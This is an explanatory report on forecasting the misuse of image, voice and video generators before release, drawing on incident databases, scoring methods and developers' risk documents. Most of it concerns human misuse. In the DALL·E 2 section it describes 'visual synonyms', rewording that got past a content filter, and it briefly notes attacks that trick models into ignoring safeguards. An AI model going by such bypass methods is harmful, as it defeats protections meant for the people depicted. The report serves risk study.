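# Forecasting the misuse of new generative media before release: images, voices and video

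## What a misuse forecast is and how it can be scored

In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can read any text aloud in a person's voice, using a fifteen-second recording of that person speaking. When OpenAI published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), more than a year later, a small group of partners was using the model and the company had not decided whether to release it widely. The decision depended on what the public would do with the model, but the public had not yet had access to it.

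A pre-release forecast is any claim that a developer or an outsider makes before a model's public release about which misuse will occur, how much of it, by whom or when. Misuse means harm that someone causes by deliberately using a model against others. It excludes harm from the model's own errors. A modality is the kind of content a model produces, such as text, images, speech or video. Forecasts are hardest to make when a model is the first to produce a modality convincingly, because there is no record of abuse of similar models to consult. The forecaster then has to argue from older tools, small tests or imagination.

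### The path to release

A new model usually reaches the public in stages. The developer's own staff test it first, followed by red teamers, which are people or programs that try to make it produce harmful output. Chosen users then get a preview before general release. Opening a model to successively larger groups and watching how each one uses it is called staged release. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the document published at release to describe the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes this sequence for Sora, a video generator. OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, and early that year red teamers tried a version without the finished product's safeguards. From September to December, red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations. Some 300 early users also sent the model over 500,000 requests in nine months. Sora opened to adults on 9 December, but OpenAI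 let only some of them upload pictures or videos of real people, so that it could watch how they used the feature.

The path continues after general release, because competitors build the same thing. In August 2025 Google gave trusted testers a preview of Genie 3, a "world model" that generates scenes a user can move around in. It opened the model to paying subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Four days later Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, described the capability as a commodity. By then the start-up World Labs was selling access to a comparable model, and the Chinese company Tencent had published an open-weight one. Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters, alter them and, with a powerful enough computer, run the model without the developer's safeguards.

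Google has since begun another staged release with Genie 4, which adds speech and much more lifelike people. It gave the model to a small group of testers in October 2026 and plans a wider release, but has set no date for it (Wright, 2026, *Google's New AI World Model Can Generate Human Voices, Not Just Video*).

A developer's safeguards apply only on its own service, so it can correctly forecast little abuse of its product even though the same abuse is common on a copy run by someone else.

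Misuse forecasts appear in system cards and launch posts, and in outsiders' papers, rankings and bets. Usage policies also contain them, since a rule against something implies that somebody expects it. Many forecasts are implicit in product decisions. By limiting uploads of real people in Sora, OpenAI in effect judged that this feature invited more abuse than others. It made much the same judgement for Sora 2. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes an initial release by limited invitation, with restrictions on all video uploads and on images showing a photorealistic person.

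### Lists and forecasts

Most of what developers publish about misuse is a list. In the Sora card, OpenAI named misuses including the use of people's likenesses without permission, non-consensual intimate imagery (real or synthetic sexual images or video of a person, made or shared without their consent), bullying, defamation, fraud and disinformation. It gave no probability, number of victims or date for any of them.

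Such a list can hardly be wrong. OpenAI wrote only that fraud with Sora was possible, so that entry would still be correct if fraud had turned out to be rare. The headings are also broad enough to include abuse that nobody specified. In October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison's blog carried an account of a Sora profile made up entirely of videos of women with big, pregnant bellies, a kind of fetish content, and Willison warned people against letting strangers reuse their image. The heading "misuse of likeness" covers this case but hardly counts as a prediction of it.

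A forecast states a probability, a quantity or an order of importance that events can contradict. One example is a 70 percent chance of a voice-cloning fraud above a million dollars within a year. Another is a ranking that puts sexual deepfakes above political ones, because counts may later show the reverse. Weather forecasters have long argued for stating uncertainty openly. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who called omitting it "an extreme form of inconsistency" that greatly reduces a forecast's value.

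A document can contain numbers without being a forecast. In Sora's system card, OpenAI reported that its safeguards stopped 97.59 percent of roughly 200 violating samples of nudity and suggestive content. That figure measures how well a filter worked on prepared material. Estimating the expected harm also requires the number of attempts, which the card does not give. If the filter worked equally well in public use, about 24 attempts would get through out of a thousand, but about 24,000 would if there were a million.

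### Five points of comparison

Any misuse forecast can be checked on what kind of harm occurs, who causes it, with which tool, on what scale and when. The table uses an invented forecast about a voice model to compare vague wording with wording that events could contradict.

| Point | Loose wording | Wording that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Impersonation | Phone calls in a cloned voice that persuade relatives to send money |
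| Who does it | Bad actors | Organised fraud groups, more often than people who know the victim |
| Tool | AI voice technology | This model, through the developer's own service |
| Scale | Widespread | More than 1,000 police reports in the United States |
| When | In future | Within twelve months of general release |

Scoring the points separately matters because forecasts are often only partly right. A developer may foresee the fraud but expect professional criminals to commit it, when the culprits turn out to be relatives. Safeguards built to stop professionals may then do little. Or there may be as many fraudulent calls as predicted, but made with a rival's model, so the forecast was right about the danger to the public even though it named the wrong product.

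Without a date, a forecast that has not come true can always be called early, so nobody can ever count it as a false alarm. Scale is hard to score in practice because somebody has to count the cases, and the usual source, the incident database (a public collection of reported cases of harm involving AI), depends mostly on news coverage.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The simplest way to score misuse forecasts is to sort possible harms by whether they were predicted and whether they occurred. A harm that was predicted and occurred is a hit. One that occurred without being predicted is a miss, and one that was predicted but did not occur is a false alarm. A harm that was not predicted and did not occur is a correct negative.

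Meteorologists learned in 1884 how misleading a careless count of these can be. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story of J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps who forecast each day whether conditions in eighteen districts favoured tornadoes. His results over three months were these:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
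| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6 percent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2 percent. Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were in the bottom-right cell, the easy cases in which he forecast no tornado and none occurred. He correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55 percent, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. Gilbert proposed dividing the hits by all cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives 28 out of 123, or about 23 percent.

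Gilbert's ratio suits misuse because it does not need a count of correct negatives. Glahn (2005) observed that this count is unknown even for tornado warnings. For misuse, correct negatives are harms that nobody predicted and nobody committed, and their number has no natural limit. The ratio also penalizes long, indiscriminate lists because it counts false alarms. A developer that names every conceivable abuse gets a perfect hit rate, and only the false alarms show how little the list distinguished likely abuses from unlikely ones.

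### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts that carry probabilities can be scored on two further measures. One is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about four in five of them happen.

The Brier score measures how far forecast probabilities were from the outcomes. In the simple version explained in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, the score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² across all forecasts, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

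The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster really believes that a harm has an 80 percent chance of occurring. If she states 0.8, she can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to certainty would raise the expected score to 0.20, and retreating to a safe 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. In general, for a true belief *p* and a stated probability *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest exactly when *f* equals *p*. The meteorologist Glenn Brier was after this property. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems tempted forecasters into "hedging", that is, into predicting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. (His original score also adds the squared error for the event's not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

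A score means little unless it is compared with what someone with no skill could have achieved. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, while someone who answered "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. Thirty percent is the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. Someone who always forecasts the base rate will be well calibrated but won't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Brier added that forecasts near 0 or 1 are the most useful, provided they are right.

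The score has two weaknesses when applied to misuse. First, new modalities are few, and a single result proves almost nothing, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will receive the bad score of 0.64 on one in five of her 80 percent forecasts. Second, squared errors ignore how much harm a mistake does. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of fog at airports, where a miss is so serious that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified, although the score penalises it harshly. Developers worried about child abuse material are in a similar position. They would do better to state the probability they believe, say 10 percent, and take precautions as if the harm were coming, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a probability was deliberately inflated or just a bad forecast.

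### When the outcome does not settle the matter

Some forecasts fail because people believe them and act to prevent the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the self-defeating prediction. Econlib gives the example of warnings of mass starvation, which helped spur farm research that has since made starvation on that scale unlikely. OpenAI gave a warning of this type when it announced Voice Engine and advised phasing out voice recognition as a way into bank accounts. If banks comply and no wave of cloned-voice break-ins follows, a simple count will record a false alarm. But someone who made a bad forecast could also claim that the warning prevented the harm. That claim deserves belief only with evidence that someone acted on the warning, and preferably with a comparison between banks that dropped voice recognition and banks that kept it.

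Withholding the model has a similar effect, because nobody can find out what the public would have done with it. OpenAI's later post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, still described the model as "not widely available yet".

Other forecasts hold only under particular safeguards, which companies change. After Sora 2 came out in September 2025, OpenAI had to crack down on videos of public figures, including Michael Jackson (Michigan Public, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). In March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app, a decision that *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) attributes to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power. A forecast of Sora's misuse in its second year therefore has no outcome to be scored against. OpenAI also changed its safeguards for still images. It published its election policies for ChatGPT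 in May 2026 and added in October that images of election interference would look like cartoons (Pearl, *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, 2026). If someone had forecast in May how many photorealistic fakes ChatGPT would produce by November, the safeguards would have changed before the forecast could be scored.

If a forecast assumes the launch safeguards and the developer later changes them, it is fairer to score the period before the change separately than to void the whole forecast like a conditional bet. Voiding is simpler, but developers often tighten safeguards because abuse has already begun, so it would discard many of the cases in which the pessimists were right. It is also fairer to ask forecasters for two probabilities, one with the launch safeguards and one with stricter ones.

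The last difficulty is that some harm would have happened anyway. A prediction that voice fraud will rise after a release may come true even if the criminals used another tool, or could have used one just as easily. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, centre their analysis on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If 1,000 frauds follow a release and 900 would have happened without it, the marginal harm is 100 frauds.

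Kapoor and colleagues designed their six-step framework for open-weight models. The analyst names the threat, including the method and the likely culprits; describes the existing risk; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence of added risk; assesses how easily defences could adapt; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When the researchers checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps, they found that six were incomplete. They added that the incomplete studies could still be right, but could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

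Kapoor and colleagues reached different estimates of the marginal risk of open models in two cases. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable, because people could tune them to depict a specific person, amateurs could use the result, and the models ran on an ordinary laptop with the guardrails removed. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. That second judgement, made in February 2024, explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, so it could become outdated as models improve.

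The misuse that a release adds also cannot be observed directly, because nobody can rerun the same year without the release. The estimate depends on the baseline, which may be the world before any such model or a world with only a restricted version, and this choice can determine the result. Twenty releases may together add a great deal of misuse even if each adds almost nothing compared with the model released the month before. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework covers only known kinds of risk, so it leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of.

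## Recorded incidents compared with the risks that were listed

Checking a forecast of misuse requires knowing what misuse took place, and for AI systems that information comes mostly from three public incident databases. Several research teams have compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers, academics and companies had written down, and OpenAI has compared its early fears with the abuse it encountered.

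### How the databases collect cases

Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and volunteer editors check them and group those about the same event into one incident (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, 2025). According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the editors keep two further categories. A "variant" closely resembles an incident already on file, and an "issue" is a harm that somebody has warned of but nobody has yet observed. Anyone counting entries has to watch for both, because a repeat of an old fraud may be recorded as a variant, and an issue is a kind of forecast.

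The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on people to review each case. The third database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses software to gather and cluster news reports. It includes hazards as well as harm that has occurred.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on the choice of database. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three databases in September 2026, merged the duplicates and removed OECD reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Of the 9,001 remaining incidents since 2016, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone.

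### What the databases miss

All three rely on publicised incidents, so they include few victims whose cases stayed private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons people and institutions keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud and abuse. When classmates share a fake nude of a teenager, the incident will usually appear in a database only if a parent goes to the press or a case goes to court. In the 1,331 child-related incidents behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, rather than from the child. The sources were also mostly in English, so abuse in much of the world is probably undercounted.

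Slow harms are missing from the databases for a different reason. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, and AIID also records single events. Neither database has an obvious place for a gradual loss of trust in recorded evidence, because it has no specific date.

Fraud is a particular problem because even reported cases often lack the detail a forecaster needs. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) notes that incident reports rarely specify which AI model the criminals used. A prediction that fraudsters will use one company's voice model may therefore be impossible to score, even when everyone agrees that they used some voice model.

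Press interest also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public excitement about AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database (AIID), while familiarity makes each new case less newsworthy. The researchers suspect that underreporting has a much larger effect than excitement.

The most serious gap for anyone who wants a rate is the lack of a denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

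recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

Suppose that people use voice models 100 million times in a year, that one use in 100,000 is a fraud, and that the press covers one fraud in a hundred. That makes 1,000 frauds and ten recorded cases. If both use and the share of frauds covered double the next year, there are 2,000 frauds and 40 recorded cases. The count has quadrupled, although each use is as dangerous as before. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies knows how much the models are used, and the incident databases do not collect this information. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat a database count as a lower bound on harm.

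The number of entries in an incident database may not reflect the number of people harmed, because one entry can cover a single victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the later entries described whole groups of users.

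### Hotlines, complaints and company records

Abuse hotlines and police complaint desks take reports directly from people, so they can count cases that journalists never hear about. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assesses suspected child sexual abuse material and records how much of it is AI-generated. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from victims of online crime, including fraud with synthetic media.

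*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combines both sources with AIID, surveys of victims and news reports to compare the threats that deepfake researchers prepared for with the harm that followed. For fraud, it counts complaints that mention synthetic media rather than adding up dollar losses, because the loss figures combine AI-assisted fraud with ordinary email fraud against businesses. This helps, but the count still misses victims who never realised that the voice on the telephone was artificial.

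Each of these sources is also narrow. A hotline for child abuse material doesn't track election fakes, and figures from NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, cover only the United States. Companies' own reports of abuse have another bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that they depend on how much a company spends on detection, and that they include harm the company prevented, for example by banning accounts.

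The news-based databases cover many kinds of harm, so they are most useful for checking whether a forecast predicted the right kinds. Complaint and hotline data, where they exist, are better for judging its predictions of scale.

### What 499 generative AI incidents involved

The most careful hand count is in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). It covers the 499 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC in which a generative system was at fault. It leaves out the OECD monitor because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly. For each incident, two researchers recorded the system's modality, who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. They trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed all their disagreements. When a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed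 the worst. For example, after a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the advice had been wrong.

Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40 percent, more than any other failure. Problematic collection or use of data came next with 86, followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI with 80 and hallucination, the invention of false information, with 56. Deepfakes accounted for most of the malicious cases, which included impersonation, false political stories, sexual images and scams.

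Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all types of AI, which found that the person harmed was usually the user and that most harm was not malicious. A forecaster who took base rates from those earlier incidents would have expected the wrong victims. Developers are also limited in what they can learn from their own customers, because the subject of a fake video may have no account with the company and no way of knowing which company to complain to.

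The breakdown by modality points the same way:

| Output of the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Text | 219 |
| Images | 93 |
| Video | 76 |
| Audio | 49 |
| More than one modality | 62 |

Malicious use was the most common failure in every group except text, where hallucination was prevalent. A forecaster relying on experience with chatbots would therefore have worried too much about errors and too little about abuse when the first convincing voice and video models arrived. Fewer incidents involved audio than images, but nobody can rank the modalities by danger per use without knowing how often people used each kind of model.

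Li and colleagues assigned the label "unanticipated use" to only six of 499 incidents. This figure has the most obvious bearing on foresight, but it is also the easiest to misuse. It does not show that developers foresaw the other 493 incidents, or nearly 99 percent.

The six incidents with this label don't show how often developers failed to foresee misuse. The coders applied the label when a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of its system, which they had to judge from public accounts of the incident. A news story about a fraud seldom mentions what the developer's staff had expected two years earlier, and without that information the coders had little reason to apply the label. Many of the 499 incidents were also hallucinations or disputes over training data, which have nothing to do with foreseeing misuse. Dividing the six by the 198 malicious incidents would not solve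 the problem, because some of the six may not have been malicious.

The six cases show that press accounts rarely presented an incident as a use nobody had thought of. That fits the view that most reported abuse is of a familiar kind, but it doesn't show whether anyone foresaw how much abuse there would be, who would commit it or how soon. To find that out, researchers would have to identify the model used in each malicious incident and look up what its developer had written before release.

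### What developers and researchers wrote down

Rao and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, on a much larger scale. They started from Hugging Face, a website where companies, academics and hobbyists share AI models. Models there often come with a model card, a short document describing what the model does and where it fails. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116, or 14 percent, had a section on risks. About 85 percent of those sections had no substance, usually because the uploader had left the default template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. After removing copies and merging near-identical wording, the researchers had 2,863 distinct risks.

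The study used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories. It then compared these risks with the 967 in the MIT Risk Repository, which draws on 43 academic and industry frameworks, and with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of January 2025.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' list | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
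| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| *of which fraud, scams and targeted manipulation* | 2.4% | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Rao and colleagues concluded that both groups of experts paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, probably because these depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. Researchers also wrote far more about social and economic harm than the recorded incidents would suggest, but Rao and colleagues called this forward-looking, since such harm takes longer to appear and rarely makes the news.

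### Whether the gap is a blind spot

The main difficulty is that a risk's share of mentions doesn't measure how likely developers thought it was. The shares in each column add up to 100 percent, so a developer who adds five sentences about biased training data lowers the share of misuse without thinking misuse any less likely. On a card with nine technical warnings and one about impersonation, misuse has a 10 percent share even if the writer is certain that impersonation will happen. Absolute numbers would give the opposite impression. Developers mentioned fraud and manipulation 912 times and the researchers' list mentioned them only 44 times, but this doesn't mean that developers were twenty times as alert to fraud.

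The cards also mostly describe the wrong models for this purpose. About 62 percent of the models on Hugging Face were language models, whereas Li and colleagues found malicious use to be most prominent in images, audio and video. A developer describing a translation model has no reason to warn of cloned voices. The incidents involve AI of every kind, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. However, Rao and colleagues found that misuse's share of the risks developers mentioned had quadrupled since 2022, which they thought was probably connected with the growing number of models that handle more than text.

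Copying distorts the figures further. Ninety-six percent of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and the table's comparison counts all 37,401 mentions, including repeats. Rao and colleagues defended this by arguing that the same risk can also recur in several academic frameworks, and the same type of harm in several incidents. But when thousands of people upload modified versions of one model and keep its card, the percentages mostly reflect what the first author happened to write, and every copy repeats that author's omissions, such as fraud.

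News coverage favours striking stories, which inflates the share of misuse among recorded incidents. A deepfaked executive is more likely to be reported than a model that works badly in Finnish. Rao and colleagues acknowledged possible media bias. The sorting was also imperfect. When they tested GPT-4o on the researchers' list, it agreed with the human labels 83 percent of the time, and misuse was among the categories where it disagreed most.

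Finally, the study compared cards that existed in July 2024 with incidents from many earlier years and a few later months, so it did not ensure that the forecasts came before the outcomes. A developer who had read about a deepfake fraud and then warned of it would improve the apparent match without having predicted anything.

These objections most weaken the 4 percent figure for developers. Two of them don't apply to the researchers' list, which contains no copied cards and was not limited to the models on one website. Misuse makes up 16.6 percent of that list, not far below its 22.4 percent share of incidents. The gap comes from one category, fraud and targeted manipulation. The other kinds of misuse, such as large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks, make up about 12 percent of the researchers' list and about 8 percent of the incidents reported in the news. If experts overlook any kind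 of misuse, it is probably small crimes against individuals. This conclusion is tentative, because a framework may list fraud only once even if its writer expects it to be common.

The wording of the cards is better evidence of weak forecasting than the percentages. The card for one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues remarked that this description could apply to many harms and does not help anyone prevent them.

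### A comparison that respects the order of events

In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues checked what companies had written before each incident. They used filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies, including filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. Two language models sorted the incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and in checks their sorting agreed closely with that of human coders.

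For 950 of the incidents, half the total, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. In another 99 cases, it added the risk afterwards. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and mass surveillance. Broader categories narrowed the gap, but even when the researchers counted any mention of any AI harm as a match, 26 percent of incidents still had no match.

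The dates make this a stronger design than a comparison of shares, but it measures disclosure rather than foresight. The law covers risks that might cost investors money. A company's lawyers may fully expect its video model to produce election fakes and still leave them out because they don't expect a lawsuit. Model cards raise the same doubt, since an uploader has little to gain from describing how strangers might abuse the model. In both cases, the writer may have expected much more misuse than they had reason to disclose.

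### Reported misuse in 2023 and early 2024

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its sister organisations Jigsaw and Google.org, covers only misuse. The researchers gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, using their own keyword searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. After removing duplicates, they had 191 cases. The period ended nine months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public, so the results describe an early stage of the technology.

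In nearly nine cases out of ten, people used features the systems offered. The rest involved attacks on the systems, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and almost all of those were researchers' demonstrations. Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks outside research. One was a tool that artists used to spoil their pictures as training data for companies that took them without permission. Most misuse needed little technical skill, and many of the methods, including impersonation scams and forged evidence, were older than generative AI.

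The researchers also counted how often each tactic appeared with each modality. Impersonation appeared 56 times, 28 of them with audio and 21 with video. Non-consensual intimate imagery appeared 24 times, almost always as images or video. Fake online personas and mass-produced content relied mainly on text and images. Forecasting the misuse of a voice model would therefore have required a quite different forecast from that for an image model.

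Of the cases, 27 percent aimed to influence public opinion, 21 percent to make money from products and services, 18 percent to defraud and about 6 percent to harass. The harassment figure does not capture all of the sexual abuse. In the table that sets tactics against goals, intimate imagery appears 11 times under profit and eight times under harassment, because the press had reported on websites that sold fake nudes of celebrities or offered to "undress" women in customers' photographs. A forecast that considered only acquaintances seeking revenge would have missed these commercial sites.

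Politics probably ranks first in these figures partly because journalists write about it. Marchal and colleagues raised this problem themselves, noting that manipulation of people's likeness might be the most common tactic or might just attract the most attention. Their count is good evidence that certain kinds of abuse had begun by early 2024, but it doesn't reliably show which kind did the most harm.

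### OpenAI's fears and what it found

OpenAI has published its own account of where its expectations went wrong, a rarer type of evidence from a developer. The story begins with GPT-2, a language model the company announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the concerns at the time about fake news, impersonation in emails, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI had built the model in four sizes and released only the smallest at first. It released larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

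The staged release was meant to let OpenAI change course. In August the company wrote that malicious use of the third model could alter its plan to release the fourth. Its staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They divided possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They found some discussion of misuse, which they attributed to publicity around the launch. It had declined by mid-May. Those discussing it showed little understanding of the technology, and nobody seemed to be writing code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than OpenAI had thought.

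When OpenAI released the largest model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some outsiders thought the alarm was excessive. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

The warning cannot simply be called a false alarm. OpenAI had not said when misuse would occur or how much there would be. Its staff could read public forums but, as they acknowledged, could not see what states or organised criminals were doing. Anyone who had downloaded a released version could also run it in private. Nine months was a short time, and the model was hard to use. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to become easier. They warned that a simple public interface for producing text in bulk would let unskilled people cause harm, and said they could not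 predict when one would appear.

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, over the internet. Access started as a private beta, and the company ended its waiting list only after it had grown more confident of catching misuse. Because the text passed through its own servers, OpenAI could see much more of what people did with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company found over almost two years. OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3 and for malicious software from Codex, its programming model. It had since stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

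OpenAI wrote that it had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. The medical spam seems to belong to the second group, because the GPT-2 report had already mentioned spam several times. In that case, the list included the risk but ranked it too low. This had practical consequences because OpenAI had first designed its rules and abuse detection around the threats it expected, and it was slower to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

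The account also shows how much the public databases leave out. Journalists are unlikely to hear about people acting out racist fantasies with a language model in private, so a count of news reports would probably miss this kind of misuse. A company's records are also incomplete, because a skilled propagandist may look like an ordinary customer. OpenAI gave no totals for each type of abuse, so outsiders cannot tell how far influence operations fell short of expectations or how much of the surprise came from what its staff had learned to detect.

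OpenAI directly tested one safeguard, its limits on how much GPT-3 could write at a time. It had set them because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so it expected long texts to be the danger. In a pilot study, it found that the limits made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk.

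## Image generators: what was foreseen and what followed

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic pictures. It also published *DALL·E 2 Preview Risks and Limitations*, in which Pamela Mishkin and four colleagues described how people might abuse the model. The document is a good test of foresight because they wrote it before the public could use DALL·E 2, and more than four years have passed since.

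The technical paper on the model, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), leaves most of the discussion of risk to Mishkin's team. It makes one prediction of its own, that generated images will show fewer signs of their origin as the technology matures, so people will more easily mistake fakes for real photographs and real photographs for fakes. The first half of this prediction came true. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, used to recognise many synthetic abuse images by their polished look. By 2025 they were also finding grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

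### What OpenAI warned of

The general warning, which the AI Incident Database quotes, was that without sufficient guardrails people could use models like DALL·E 2 to make "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". Fawzi's newsletter article *DALL·E 2*, from the time of the launch, lists six specific risks from the document: explicit content; bias; harassment, bullying and exploitation; disinformation; economic effects; and copyright. Of these, only explicit content, harassment and disinformation are mainly risks of misuse.

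OpenAI had already found a way around DALL·E 2's filter for explicit content. The filter blocked a request for a dead horse in a pool of blood but allowed one for a horse sleeping in a pool of red liquid. OpenAI called such descriptions "visual synonyms".

The harassment warning concerned editing. A user could add people or objects to an existing photograph, or remove them, and the model would match the shadows and reflections. Fawzi noted that other software could do this too, but DALL·E 2 made it much quicker and easier to learn. This argument about marginal risk proved important later.

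The worry about disinformation was that people would generate realistic pictures of events that had not happened. TOPBOTS, an AI publication that reviewed the document in 2022, gave burning buildings as an example.

The findings on bias were more concrete than any of these. The model drew women when asked for a flight attendant, and unspecific requests tended to produce white people and Western settings. OpenAI could establish this by typing in requests and looking at the results. It could not find out that way how many people would want to humiliate somebody, so the misuse sections had to describe what was possible, without giving a probability, number of victims or date.

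OpenAI also warned that the preview could influence other developers. Even if it did no direct harm, showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) quoted this warning and asked whether such an acceleration was a good thing. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research and a co-author of the OpenAI document, told Vox that some of the company's researchers had been keen to publish because they saw others catching up.

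### Why Google withheld Imagen

Google described a comparable model, Imagen, in May 2022 but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that they withheld both because people could use such models to harass others and spread misinformation, and because the models raised concerns about social and cultural exclusion.

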